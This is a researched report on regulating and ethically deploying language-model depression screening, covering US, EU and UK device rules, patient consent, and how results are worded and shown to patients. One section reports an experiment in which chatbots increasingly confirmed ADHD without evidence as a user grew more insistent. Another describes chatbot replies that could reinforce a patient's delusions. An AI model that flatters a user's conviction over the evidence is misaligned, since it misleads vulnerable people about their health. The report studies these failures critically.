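Software that advises patients or their caregivers cannot meet these conditions because the exemption depends on a professional who can check the software's reasoning and overrule it. FDA therefore treats such software as a device, although the wellness policy or enforcement discretion may still let its maker avoid a review. FDA defines a health professional as someone licensed, registered or certified to provide care. The definition includes psychologists and clinical social workers but not personnel managers, so a developer that sends depression scores to employers can't use the exemption.

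Software that supports urgent decisions is also outside the exemption. FDA reasons that a professional in a hurry has no time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. FDA's list of regulated devices includes software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and raises an alarm. An alert that a patient may be about to attempt suicide looks very similar.

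### Three products put to the test

A mood-support chatbot whose maker promises only to help users relax and manage stress probably qualifies as a wellness product. If a user seems unwell, the chatbot may suggest that seeing a professional could help. FDA allows this kind of notice as long as it does not name a disorder or call the user's results abnormal. If the maker then adds the PHQ-9 and tells users who score 10 or more that they may be depressed, the product is screening for a disorder, and the wellness policy no longer covers it.

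The line between wellness products and medical devices is less clear in use than in written policy. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records opposing views from the November 2025 meeting. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, argued that the two categories overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Earlier in the meeting, Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, said that existing FDA policy already addresses the major risks of such products. Hull was defending his own company's product, and his argument does not answer Zuckerman's main point, because a user's condition can change during a conversation while the maker's claims stay the same.

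The second product gives a clinician a depression score. If it analyzes the sound of a patient's voice, it is almost certainly a device, since FDA considers software that analyzes recorded coughs or sentences to diagnose bronchitis to be one. If it uses only words, its status depends on what it does with them. Answers to the PHQ-9 are plainly medical information. A diary is harder to classify, because FDA expects well-accepted sources to show that the information is relevant to the patient's care, and few sources support inferring depression from word choice.

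The form of the result matters too. A list of possible explanations for a patient's symptoms is a recommendation, while "major depression: yes" is what FDA calls a specific diagnostic output. FDA tolerates a single suggested diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. A tool with 88% sensitivity and specificity doesn't meet that condition in a group where 10% are depressed, because more than half of its flags are wrong.

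Most language models would have difficulty meeting the condition on independent review. FDA recommends that the developer identify the inputs, describe the data and validation results in plain language, and show how the logic applied to the particular patient. A program that adds up nine PHQ-9 answers can easily show its logic, but a model that reads a transcript and returns a score can't, because its written explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached that score.

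One of FDA's examples shows how strictly it reads this condition. In it, software ranks depression treatments for a clinician, based on published studies and the patient's record. Its inputs are clear, and the clinician has time to think, but FDA still classes it as a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. A developer that wants to sell a transcript-based depression score without FDA review would find it harder to argue that its product meets the condition.

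The third product is a chatbot that tells a member of the public that they have depression. If its maker intends it to do that, the chatbot is a device, and neither the wellness policy nor the exemption for professionals' software applies. The maker would need FDA authorization through one of three pathways. Premarket approval, for high-risk devices, requires independent proof of safety and effectiveness. A 510(k) clearance requires showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo pathway is for new kinds of low- to moderate-risk devices with no such equivalent, and it is the most likely starting point for a screening chatbot.

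FDA's guidance documents are not binding, and no list shows which unreviewed products FDA considers exempt. RAPS reports that Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the committee that it was "a very unclear space" and asked for a public register that would include products under enforcement discretion. Until one exists, a deployer should ask the developer to state in writing which route it relies on and why. If the developer has an authorization, the deployer should check that the authorized use and patient group match its own plans, because an authorization for adults in psychiatric care gives little support for using the tool with schoolchildren.

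### What the advisory committee wanted to see

FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical chatbot, reducing the clinician's role in the scenario step by step. The table shows FDA's summary of the committee's views.

| Imaginary product | Committee's view | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription therapy chatbot for adults with diagnosed major depression | Could widen access, but might miss signs of self-harm or give unsafe advice | Trials against more than a waiting list, with few exclusions; measures of daily functioning as well as the PHQ-9; the rate of missed safety events; clinician oversight at first |
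| The same chatbot without a prescription, for people already diagnosed | Worth considering only for mild depression | Evidence as strong as for supervised use; a reliable check that the user has the diagnosis; long-term safety data; a route to human care |
| Non-prescription chatbot that diagnoses and treats depression in people no clinician has diagnosed | Substantially greater risk | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; validated ways to rule out other causes; extensive randomized trials; a way to stop or call in a human when the case is uncertain or high-risk |
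| The same chatbot for several conditions related to sadness | Highest risk | Several layers of assessment; validated biological or behavioral markers; long-term research; close monitoring in use |

The committee was much more concerned about products that made their own diagnoses. Members pointed out that a diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and concluded that AI systems could not do these things reliably. Models have improved a great deal since, but the committee asked for evidence that a tool agrees with a clinician who has interviewed the same real patient, and the tests on simulated patients do not measure this.

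FDA also asked how the answers would change for patients aged 21 or under. According to Law360, the panel sat in silence before its chair, Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." Members later supported prescribed use only with continuous clinician oversight and large pediatric trials, and were strongly uncomfortable with any non-prescription or unsupervised use. They also asked who would be responsible for harm but did not settle the question.

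Each of these products goes beyond screening to treat people, and the riskier ones diagnose them first. A tool that flags patients and refers them to a clinician would avoid some of the committee's objections, since the clinician can rule out other causes. The objection about missed cases would still apply, because a clinician may never see the people the tool clears.

### What FDA has done since

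For nine months after the meeting, FDA published no policy that followed from it. On August 18, 2026, the agency released a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. The web page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and says it proposes no change in policy.

The paper suggests judging risk by the harm that could follow if someone relies on a wrong result and by how independently the software acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists four levels of independence: information that doesn't direct the user, information that does, action under supervision and fully independent action. A screening tool that tells a clinician "consider a depression assessment" would be near the low end, and one that tells a patient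 to start treatment would be higher.

This framework does not help a developer who is unsure whether its tool is a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA's paper leaves that question open. The FDA's paper also doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels correspond to the existing device classes.

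In the paper, FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would work better for false alarms, which clinicians see and can report, than for missed cases. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen had warned the committee against this approach, saying that FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later.

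The paper also considers devices built on another company's model. The device maker would have to evaluate the finished product, and FDA asks how to detect and respond to changes in the underlying model. Model developers could voluntarily file information with FDA, which device makers could cite, with permission, in their own applications. MedTech Dive reports that FDA would keep these files confidential, so a clinic would probably not see them. A deployer therefore needs a contract that requires notice of any model change. FDA can already agree in advance to planned updates to AI devices, so a deployer can also ask whether an authorized product has an agreed update plan.

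*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health providers and device companies had submitted hundreds of comments by the time the comment period closed on October 19. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring after sale because current standards are too loose. Elad Walach, who runs the medical AI company Aidoc, called specific guidance helpful but not critical. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that many companies are keeping to functions that don't trigger device rules.

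FDA has not authorized any generative-AI device for mental health. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive after the August paper that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with some AI component, none of them generative. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a status page on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 entries on FDA's list in late September and found no generative product for a mental-health condition. FDA's broader statement in its 2025 briefing paper, that it had authorized no AI device at all for mental health, is harder to defend, because Moen's *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (2026) points to six AI aids for diagnosing autism on the same list.

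The FDA has authorized other mental-health software. On July 30, 2026, it cleared Motivista, a prescription smartphone app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. Kuntz (2026) reports in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* that a phase 3 trial supported it and that patients use it alongside care from a clinician. Because Motivista does not converse with patients, its clearance gives a chatbot maker only weak support for claiming equivalence.

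A deployer may also come across products in TEMPO, an FDA pilot programme that lets companies collect data from real use without prior authorization. One participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone. Participation doesn't mean FDA has authorized the product. FDA also lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental-health devices among the documents it is preparing this fiscal year.

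### Kintsugi

Kintsugi, a Californian company, tried to take a depression screen through the full regulatory process. Its software looked for signs of depression and anxiety in people's voices during routine conversations. Its chief executive, Grace Chang, told the committee that the company had tested the software against structured clinical interviews in blinded trials and would soon submit a De Novo application. She also complained about long reviews and uncertainty over who would pay for the product.

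Kintsugi closed in early 2026, before FDA had decided whether to authorize its screen, and released much of its technology as open source. This suggests that a small company can complete the expensive comparison with clinical interviews and still run out of time during the review. It doesn't show that the screen was inaccurate. Other companies may now use Kintsugi's models in their products, but its trial results would apply to those products only if the new developer has kept the same model, cut-off and patient group.

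### The European Union and Britain

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, whether software is a medical device also depends on the maker's intended purpose, which can be predicting a disease as well as diagnosing it. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes. It moves to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, which a maker of suicide-risk software would find hard to rule out. From Class IIa upward, an independent organization called a notified body must assess the product before sale. The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a professional can check, so a clinician-facing depression score that is exempt from review in the United States may need a certificate in Germany.

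The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. AI is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body must assess. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and design for human oversight. Deployers must follow the instructions and monitor the system in use. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices, and to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring. The device rules apply in full in the meantime.

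The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces Britain's device rules, which derive from older EU law. Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental-health technology, developers should consider both the product's purpose and what the software does. Software that uses a person's answers to produce an individual assessment of a disorder is probably a device, while an app that displays fixed information about depression is unlikely to be one. Much software still falls into Class I, where the maker certifies its own product, so a British buyer should ask for the product's class as well as its registration.

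Limbic Access, made by the same company as the voice agent in the American pilot, is a chatbot that people in England use to refer themselves to the National Health Service's talking therapy services. It collects their symptoms and questionnaire answers, estimates which disorder is most likely and passes the information to a clinician, who carries out the assessment. It received a Class IIa medical device certificate in Britain in 2023. As Limbic's researchers first described it, the estimate came from a machine-learning classifier trained on earlier patients' records, not from a large language model. The certificate is therefore good evidence that regulators will accept AI in mental-health triage, but a poor precedent for a generative model that writes its own conclusions. A service offered a newer version should ask whether the certificate covers the model now in use.

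### General-purpose assistants

All these rules start from the maker's stated or implied purpose, and critics object that they miss the programs most people use. ChatGPT's developer doesn't sell it as a test for depression, so a user who asks "am I depressed?" gets an answer that no device regulator has examined. According to the transcript in FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), Bhatt opened the meeting by excluding broadly available AI platforms, and commercial chatbots remain outside FDA's oversight. A company that builds and tests a depression screen can therefore face years of review, while a general assistant gives the same opinion to far more people without any review.

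Regulators have good reason not to treat every assistant as a medical device. The usual argument is that they cannot review every use of a program that also writes recipes and computer code, and nobody would want FDA to approve textbooks and search engines because readers use them to diagnose themselves. This argument is weaker as a reason to ignore how an assistant replies when someone describes two weeks of low mood, because its developer can see that such conversations are common and can test the replies.

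Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illness, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not their makers market them for health. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, researchers who spoke to the committee, asked FDA to act against chatbots that falsely present themselves as licensed therapists. Their proposal fits existing law more easily, because such a false claim is evidence of how the maker intends the chatbot to be used. Some US states have gone further and restricted AI in therapy, whatever FDA decides.

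A clinic that instructs a general assistant to interview patients and report who is depressed has given it the medical purpose that its developer left out. Regulators may then treat the clinic, or the vendor that set up the tool, as the maker of a medical device and require it to produce the evidence.

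## Getting consent and deciding what the patient is told

Patient autonomy is a person's right to decide about their own assessment and care, including whether to be screened and what to be told afterwards. A regulator can approve a screening tool without knowing either decision for a particular patient. The deployer should ask each patient about the two decisions separately, because people combine them differently. One patient may accept screening to help a doctor plan treatment but prefer not to see a score. Another may want the score but object to anyone else having it.

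### What a person needs to know first

*Introducing ELLIPS* (Rocca, Pistilli and colleagues, 2024) offers a checklist for researchers who train models to infer psychiatric conditions from language. It turns seven principles of research and medical ethics into questions for each stage of a project, from choosing what the model should predict to using it in a clinic. Under its principle of autonomy, people decide for themselves, with enough information and without pressure, and researchers owe extra protection to anyone whose illness or circumstances make this difficult. Once a model is in clinical use, patients should learn how it makes predictions, where it performs badly and what clinicians do with the results, in language they can follow.

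Informed consent to screening means telling people, before they agree, at least that a language model will read their words, what it will try to infer, how often it is wrong, and who will see the result. People who type answers into a chatbot usually know that a program is reading them, but patients may not know this when their doctor uses software to transcribe appointments.

People also need to know which conditions the model looks for. Someone may be willing to discuss low mood but not trauma, and a tool that flags PTSD from the same conversation has gone beyond what they agreed to. If the tool asks the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death or self-harm, the person should be told beforehand what may happen if they report such thoughts. The drawback is that some people will answer less candidly, but those who learn of the consequences only afterwards have good reason to distrust the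 next questionnaire.

"88% accurate" is a poor description of how often the tool is wrong. For the tool in the 10,000-person calculation, used where one adult in ten is depressed, a deployer could tell patients that it misses about 12 of every 100 people with depression, and that more than half of the people it flags aren't depressed. A deployer that has no figures for patients like its own should say so.

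The notice should cover who will see the result, how long the deployer will keep it and whether the developer may train future models on the person's words. Rocca and colleagues mention that someone may be able to reconstruct training text from a finished model. A deployer therefore can't easily promise that words used for training will stay private.

One of their demands is hard to meet because a deployer can tell patients how it uses a result, but not exactly how a language model arrived at it. To be honest, the deployer should tell patients that no one can trace which of their words produced the result.

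ELLIPS is a list of questions with no standard for a good answer, and only a few of them concern use in a clinic. Two deployers could answer them all and still write very different consent forms. The list is most useful for questioning the developer. For example, a buyer can ask how the developer would tell patients about the likelihood and consequences of errors. A developer who can't answer probably hasn't measured them.

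Clinicians who have never bought a screening tool may need to have a similar conversation. *Ethical decision-making for large language model use* (Fulmer, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) advises mental-health professionals to ask clients whether they use chatbots, because clients may not mention it. It also recommends covering chatbot use in informed consent where appropriate, including what happens to private information clients type in.

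### Why accepting the terms of use is not enough

Many apps ask new users to accept a long document before they can start. Few people read it, and those who do can't accept the payment rules without also accepting the depression screen. The document also comes too early. A person who signed up for a meditation app in January has not thought about whether a model should assess their messages after a bereavement in June.

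Some laws reflect these objections. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a request for consent must be kept separate from other matters, and consent to the use of health data must be explicit. Illinois requires written consent for some uses of AI in therapy, and accepting general terms doesn't count. A clinic in the EU can often process health data without consent under a separate GDPR provision for medical care, but that doesn't mean the patient agreed to be assessed by a model.

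A better method is to use a short page, immediately before the screening, to give people the facts they need and ask whether they want to be screened and whether they want to see the result. Saying no should be as easy as saying yes.

Patients who refuse screening by a language model must not lose care as a result. Rocca and colleagues apply a standard principle of medical ethics, that decisions should be free of "controlling influences", and they include technologies among the possible sources of pressure. A waiting list can also create pressure, because someone who has waited three months for a therapist is likely to agree to anything that looks like a condition of being seen. A patient who declines should therefore keep the same place in the queue and get another form of assessment, and staff should not record the refusal as a symptom or as a failure to cooperate.

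A clinic that bought the tool because it has too few staff to interview everyone can still offer the PHQ-9 on paper. The questionnaire is free and takes a few minutes, and its totals were similar to a chatbot's in the HopeBot trial. If the clinic can't offer even that, its patients have no real choice about using the tool.

### Conversations held for another purpose

Suppose a medical practice records appointments to write up notes. Screening the transcripts for depression would cost almost nothing and might find patients the doctors missed. ELLIPS asks researchers who reuse data how they will handle a conflict between its original purpose and the new one. Here, the patients agreed to be recorded only so that their notes would be accurate.

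Doctors need no permission to notice that a patient with back pain also seems miserable, but the patient knows the doctor is paying attention, and the doctor can ask about it on the spot and drop the idea if the answer is reassuring. The program would examine every patient and leave a result in every record. Because most patients are not depressed, many of its flags would be wrong, and nobody would have asked the wrongly flagged patients about their mood. The practice should ask permission at the appointment. It should not screen old recordings unless it contacts the patients again and gets their permission.

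A general-purpose assistant that remembers earlier conversations raises the same issue. If a user asks for help with a cover letter, the assistant shouldn't volunteer that last month's messages suggest depression. It could ask how the person is doing, as a friend might, and let them decide whether to discuss it.

### Consent during a crisis

To consent, a person must be able to take in information and weigh it, and a crisis can temporarily remove that ability. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) point out in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* that people in acute distress may be unable to describe their own state, and that a series of clarifying questions can make them feel worse. A consent page about error rates and data storage could have the same effect.

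Medical ethics has long allowed clinicians to act without consent in an emergency when the patient cannot decide. This exception covers urgent help, which a depression score is not. If someone is in crisis during screening, the tool should therefore stop screening and bring in a person. The patient can decide later whether the clinic may keep any result. A service that sees people repeatedly can do better by asking them, while they are well, whom to contact and what to do in a crisis.

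A patient who consents to weekly screening may also find it threatening months later. Garcia and colleagues note that constant monitoring can increase distress in patients with paranoid symptoms, and that people who accept an occasional check-in may refuse continuous observation. The tool should make it easy to stop, and staff should not assume that wanting to stop is a sign of illness.

### When the patient is a child

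Children may not understand what a company can do with their words. Fulmer and colleagues therefore want clinicians to discuss the privacy limits of chatbots with the young client and, when applicable, with parents or guardians. But a parent who must give permission learns that the child is worried, and some children are worried about something at home. Strictly requiring parental consent would keep some of these children from asking for help.

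When an online service relies on consent to process personal data, the GDPR requires a parent's agreement for children under 16, an age that member states may lower to 13. Its preamble makes an exception for counselling and preventive services offered directly to children. In England, a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if they understand it well enough. Several US states let teenagers consent to some outpatient mental-health care.

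A school or clinic needs local legal advice on who must consent to screening a child. Whatever the law requires, it should ask for the child's agreement too, and tell the child before the first question whether a parent or teacher will see the result. It also needs evidence that the tool works for children. Assessing a child for a condition such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) depends on reports from parents and teachers, so a tool designed to work from adults' own accounts can't simply be used with children.

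### The case for telling the patient

The simplest argument for showing patients the result is that it is about them. If it is good enough for a clinic to act on, it is good enough for the patient to see, along with an explanation of its uncertainty. This holds even for a flag that is wrong more than half the time, which arguably gives little information about the patient. Patients in the EU and the United States also have a legal right to copies of most of their health records, so they may later see a result the clinic withheld, with nobody there to explain it.

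Supporters also hope that people who learn their result will get help sooner. A German trial called DISCOVER tested this. According to *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening*, 4,878 adults filled in the PHQ-9 online, and 1,178 of them scored 10 or more and had no current diagnosis of depression. The researchers randomly assigned 391 of these people to no feedback, 393 to a standard message and 394 to a tailored one. Both messages reported significant depressive symptoms, advised the person to see a professional and explained depression and its treatment. The tailored message was also adapted to the person's symptoms, treatment preferences, health insurance and area.

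Six months later, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 3.4 points in the group without feedback, 3.5 with the standard message and 3.7 with the tailored one, differences that chance easily explains (p = 0.72). The groups also did not differ in how many people sought help or started psychotherapy or antidepressants. People often take a depression test at a bad time and feel better later whatever anyone tells them. A company that only compared its flagged users before and after its message could therefore have wrongly credited the message with a 3.5-point improvement.

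The trial may understate the effect a message can have in other settings. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 948 of the participants and found that 87% already thought they had or might have depression, so they learned little from the result. Participants had volunteered for a study of "stress and psychological well-being", not for a depression test. Researchers also telephoned people in all three groups for a diagnostic interview within days, which may have prompted the group without feedback to think about depression too.

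Still, the trial showed a practical weakness of automated messages. Of the 787 people in the two feedback groups, 744 opened the message and 464 downloaded a copy, but only 248 clicked on a link or other interactive part of the page. Sikorski and colleagues report that an earlier trial by Batterham and colleagues also failed to show that such feedback gets people into care. Clinics might do better by phoning flagged patients and offering them an appointment, though DISCOVER did not test this.

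An Australian survey, *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey*, asked people about short descriptions of someone's mental health. Respondents who labeled the description as depression were more likely to say that they would seek professional help, but only when the person described was currently well and had a family or personal history of depression. For descriptions of major depression, the label made no clear difference. The survey measured intentions and can't establish cause, but it suggests that the word "depression" may have the strongest effect on people who are currently well and have the least need for help.

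The remaining argument for giving patients their results directly is that they don't have to wait for a clinician to raise the subject and can use the result to press for an appointment. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients with various conditions for four weeks and found that they used language models to make sense of medical terms, communicate with clinicians and negotiate decisions. But clinicians are better than chatbots at disagreeing with a patient who has already settled on a diagnosis.

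### Chatbots that give way to conviction

Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When conviction outpaces evidence*, tested this with ADHD, because many of its signs, such as distraction and procrastination, also occur in ordinary life. Of the 24 adults they invented, eight had a history that fitted ADHD, eight gave too little information, and eight had a more plausible explanation, such as lack of sleep or anxiety. Each case began with one statement to the chatbot, then continued for four more steps in two versions. In the first version, the user added relevant facts, such as whether the problem had existed in childhood. In the second, the user only became surer, first reporting a positive online screening test, then recognizing themselves in ADHD content, then growing certain, and finally asking the chatbot to confirm the diagnosis without a formal assessment.

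ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5 Instant), Gemini (running 3.6 Flash) and Doubao, a Chinese assistant, answered each question twice, giving 1,440 replies in total. Trained raters judged whether each reply expressed more certainty than the facts supported. The table shows the share of replies that did.

| Step in the conversation | User adds evidence | User only grows surer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.7% |
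| 2 | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 38.2% |

The failures had tripled by the fourth step, before the user asked for confirmation. Across all five steps of the version in which the user grew more convinced, ChatGPT overstated the case in 15% of its replies, Gemini in 21% and Doubao in 31%. When the user supplied real evidence, the chatbots generally expressed more or less confidence about ADHD as the evidence warranted. They could evidently use clinical information, but they also treated a user's belief as evidence.

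The experiment can't separate the effect of users' conviction from the effect of repetition, because by the last step the surer users had mentioned ADHD about six times on average and the others about once. Qin and colleagues also used one script of growing conviction for all 24 cases and started a new chat at each step with only the user's words, so replies in a real conversation might drift more or less. The figures for the last step are also hard to reconcile. Raters found that 48 of the 144 replies confirmed ADHD without support, but also that 120 handled the request for confirmation properly, so at least 24 replies were counted as both. By the second measure, which is more lenient, about 17% of replies gave way to the user.

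Even the lower figure matters to anyone deploying a tool that gives its result directly to the person assessed. If the model can discuss the result freely, a worried or insistent user may get it to give a stronger one. The tool should give its result in fixed wording tied to a score, and later conversation should not change it unless the person supplies new facts. A disclaimer is not enough either. Qin and colleagues observe that a chatbot can state that it cannot diagnose anyone while the rest of its reply assumes the diagnosis is correct.

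### The case for holding back

Critics of online screening worry most about false labels, and the DISCOVER trial offers some reassurance. Of the 820 participants interviewed, 306 (37%) did not meet the criteria for major depression. Six months later, the share of interviewees who had received a diagnosis without meeting the criteria was similar across groups, at 4.9% with the standard message, 4.1% with the tailored message and 3.5% without feedback. Unneeded treatment was no more common with feedback. These percentages rest on 11 to 13 people in each group, so the trial could have missed a modest increase. The messages also led hardly any additional people to see a doctor, so they had little chance of causing a wrong diagnosis.

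People can also label themselves as having a disorder. In *Inform and do no harm*, Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 215 young adults with no psychiatric diagnosis to one of three workshops. Before an ADHD awareness workshop, 28% of its participants rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" at least 3 out of 5. Afterwards 58% did, and a week later 52% still did, although their symptoms had not changed. Among those who attended a sleep workshop, the share stayed close to 30%. Some of the 58% were probably undecided, since 3 is the middle of the scale. But a personal screening result may well be more persuasive than a general workshop.

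The third group heard the same ADHD talk after a ten-minute lesson on the nocebo effect, in which expecting illness leads people to notice or develop symptoms. They then wrote about other possible reasons for their experiences. The share scoring 3 or more rose from 26% to only 41% and fell back to 35% within a week. Sandra and colleagues did not test which part of the lesson worked, or whether it also discouraged people who really had ADHD. Even so, it is easy to explain in a result message that ordinary causes produce similar symptoms.

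Feedback may also frighten patients, and DISCOVER's results on this are less reassuring. One month after the standard message, 37 of 300 people (12.3%) reported more frequent thoughts of death or self-harm than at the start, compared with 20 of the 312 (6.4%) who received no feedback. The difference is about one person in 17. The figure was 8.1% with the tailored message, and after six months neither feedback group differed clearly from the group without feedback.

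Sikorski and colleagues made 16 such comparisons without adjusting for their number. If feedback had no effect at all, at least one difference this strong would still appear about one time in seven. They also measured the outcome with a single question. The finding therefore warns of a possible harm but does not establish one. Even so, a developer should test any result message for this effect before sending it to thousands of people. Average depression scores alone would not reveal it.

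A result might also create the symptoms it describes. *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder* (Kaya, Savitskaya and Bloom, 2025) reviews the best experiments on this, which involve genetic tests. In one study, researchers gave people a sham test and told some of them, at random, that they carried a gene for depression. These people then reported their symptoms for the previous two weeks, averaging 13.9 on a depression questionnaire, compared with 11.1 for people told that they lacked the gene. Because the news came after those two weeks, it must have changed how people remembered or described them. An explanatory video didn't remove the difference. A gene sounds more permanent than a screening score, so a positive screening result may have a weaker effect. But diagnosis depends on what patients remember, and Kaya and colleagues suggest collecting patients' accounts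 of their symptoms before disclosing a result, which a clinic can do by holding the interview first.

Labels also change how other people see a problem. Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health*, ran two experiments in which 261 and then 684 Americans judged descriptions of people with marginal mental-health problems. When the description included a diagnosis, readers thought professional treatment more appropriate, and there was some evidence that they felt more sympathy. They also tended to see the problem as longer-lasting or less under the person's control. In the first experiment, the effects were strong for bipolar disorder and mostly absent for depression and anxiety. People who receive a diagnosis themselves react in different ways. *I Was Embarrassed to Go and See a Counsellor*, a review of research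 on stigma, describes young people who found relief and insight in a diagnosis and others who felt inadequate because of it. One 22-year-old man said that "having someone else confirm it just made me feel worse".

Finally, some people would rather not know. When researchers in one of the genetic studies offered participants their results, 66% asked for them, and of those, 92% were pleased and none regretted it. The preference of those who don't want their results is easy to respect if the tool asks in advance. If it offers an explanation only to people with a positive result, the offer itself reveals the result. A clinic should also tell patients that it may have to speak to them about an immediate danger even if they have chosen not to see their results.

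Automated feedback has shown neither a large benefit nor a large harm, so patients should usually decide what they are told. If a clinician is available, the patient can tell their story first and then hear the result in the same conversation. If nobody is available, the written message has to explain the result as a clinician would.

### Wording that is safe for most readers

A careful message may still harm a reader who interprets it unusually. Garcia and colleagues call this the problem of atypicality. A language model learns from text written by the general population, so its most likely reply usually suits a typical reader. Some psychiatric patients interpret language differently because of a delusion, intoxication or severe distress. These patients are more common in a psychiatric service than elsewhere, and the most likely reply may be the wrong one for them.

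One example is a patient with undertreated schizophrenia who tells a chatbot that a drug cartel is after him and asks what to do. Advice to call the police or hide would make sense for someone in real danger but would reinforce this patient's delusion. A paranoid reader could even take the phrase "do everyone a favour, please" as an invitation to suicide.

Garcia and colleagues argue that making the model more truthful would not solve the problem, because a chatbot can't check whether the cartel exists, and the truth alone would not determine what it should say. A psychiatrist might acknowledge the patient's fear, gently challenge the belief or change the subject, depending on the patient and the stage of treatment. Training the model on psychiatric conversations would help with common patterns, but patients with the same diagnosis differ greatly. To tailor replies to each person, the model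 would need continuous data on their life, which again raises the problem of consent to monitoring.

Garcia and colleagues argue from invented or reported cases and do not measure how often such harm occurs. Printed leaflets have the same problem, because they too are written for a typical reader and can't detect when someone has misunderstood them. A chatbot could at least ask what the person took the message to mean. The argument is strongest for conversations in which the model composes its own replies, since no one can check those replies in advance.

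A fixed result message may also harm some patients, because the people who receive a positive result are not typical readers. Someone with severe depression may take "significant symptoms" as proof that they are a burden. Someone with paranoid thoughts may read "we analyzed your messages" as evidence that they are being watched. DISCOVER found no average effect on depression and possibly more suicidal thoughts in a minority, which would fit this pattern but doesn't confirm it.

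Garcia and colleagues propose introducing such systems in stages. A clinic would begin with low-risk patients, such as people with mild depression, supervise the system closely, and record every conversation. It would then extend the system to one new group at a time and withdraw permission if problems appeared. To test a result message, a clinic can start more simply by asking a dozen patients with different diagnoses to explain it in their own words.

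The meaning of words also varies by place. *Diagnostic labelling of mental health in young people*, a comment on Altmann's study from the perspective of Kenya, South Africa and Zimbabwe, notes that young people in Kenyan cities may use "being depressed" to mean ordinary sadness. In some poorer communities, people attribute milder symptoms to hardship or loss and seek material or spiritual help. A translated message telling them to see a psychologist may make little sense to them.

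### A result message, badly and better written

Consider an adult whom a clinic's tool has flagged for depression, in a group where 45% of flags are right. The person has agreed to see the result. A bad message might read:

> Our advanced AI has analyzed your conversation and detected MODERATE DEPRESSION. Our AI is 88% accurate. Untreated depression can become severe and even life-threatening. Tap here to start your treatment plan today. This is not medical advice.

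The first sentence presents a guess as a finding. The second will lead most readers to think that they have an 88% chance of being depressed, when the figure is 45%. The warning frightens people at the moment when some of them are most vulnerable, and the link offers treatment to the 55% who don't have depression. The last sentence contradicts everything above it and helps only the company's lawyers. A better message might read:

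A clinic could send this message to a patient whose answers suggest depression: "Thank you for answering our questions. You told us that on most days in the past two weeks you slept badly, felt tired and enjoyed things less than usual. It would be worth talking to someone about this. A computer program produced this result, which is often wrong and is not a diagnosis. Of every 100 people here who get this result, about 45 have depression and about 55 do not. Stress, grief, a physical illness or a medicine can cause similar problems. Sam Reed, one of our nurses, can talk with you on Thursday at 10:20. Reply 'yes' to keep that time or 'change' to pick another. If you would rather not come, your other care will stay the same. Only you and Sam's team can see this result. If you feel worse before then, call us on the number below at any hour. If you think you might harm yourself, call the emergency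 number now."

This version begins with the person's own answers, as DISCOVER's tailored message did. It gives the odds both for and against, because "45% likely" alone might alarm one reader and reassure another. It lists other possible causes to limit any nocebo effect. It offers a named nurse and a definite time instead of on-screen links, which most people in DISCOVER did not click. A clinic should send this text only if it has a nurse available on Thursday and someone to answer the telephone at night.

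The figure of 45 is an average over everyone the tool flags. In Kroenke's PHQ-9 study, major depression was far more common among people with very high scores than among those just above the cut-off. A clinic with enough data should therefore give separate odds for low and high scores. Otherwise, someone who barely crossed the cut-off would worry too much, and someone far above it might not seek care.

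People whom the tool clears need a careful message too. In a survey cited by Kaya and colleagues, 57.5% of respondents said a low-risk genetic result would make them consider themselves resilient to depression whatever happened in their lives. The message should explain that their answers did not suggest depression but that the check sometimes misses it, and offer the same appointment to anyone who feels unwell anyway.

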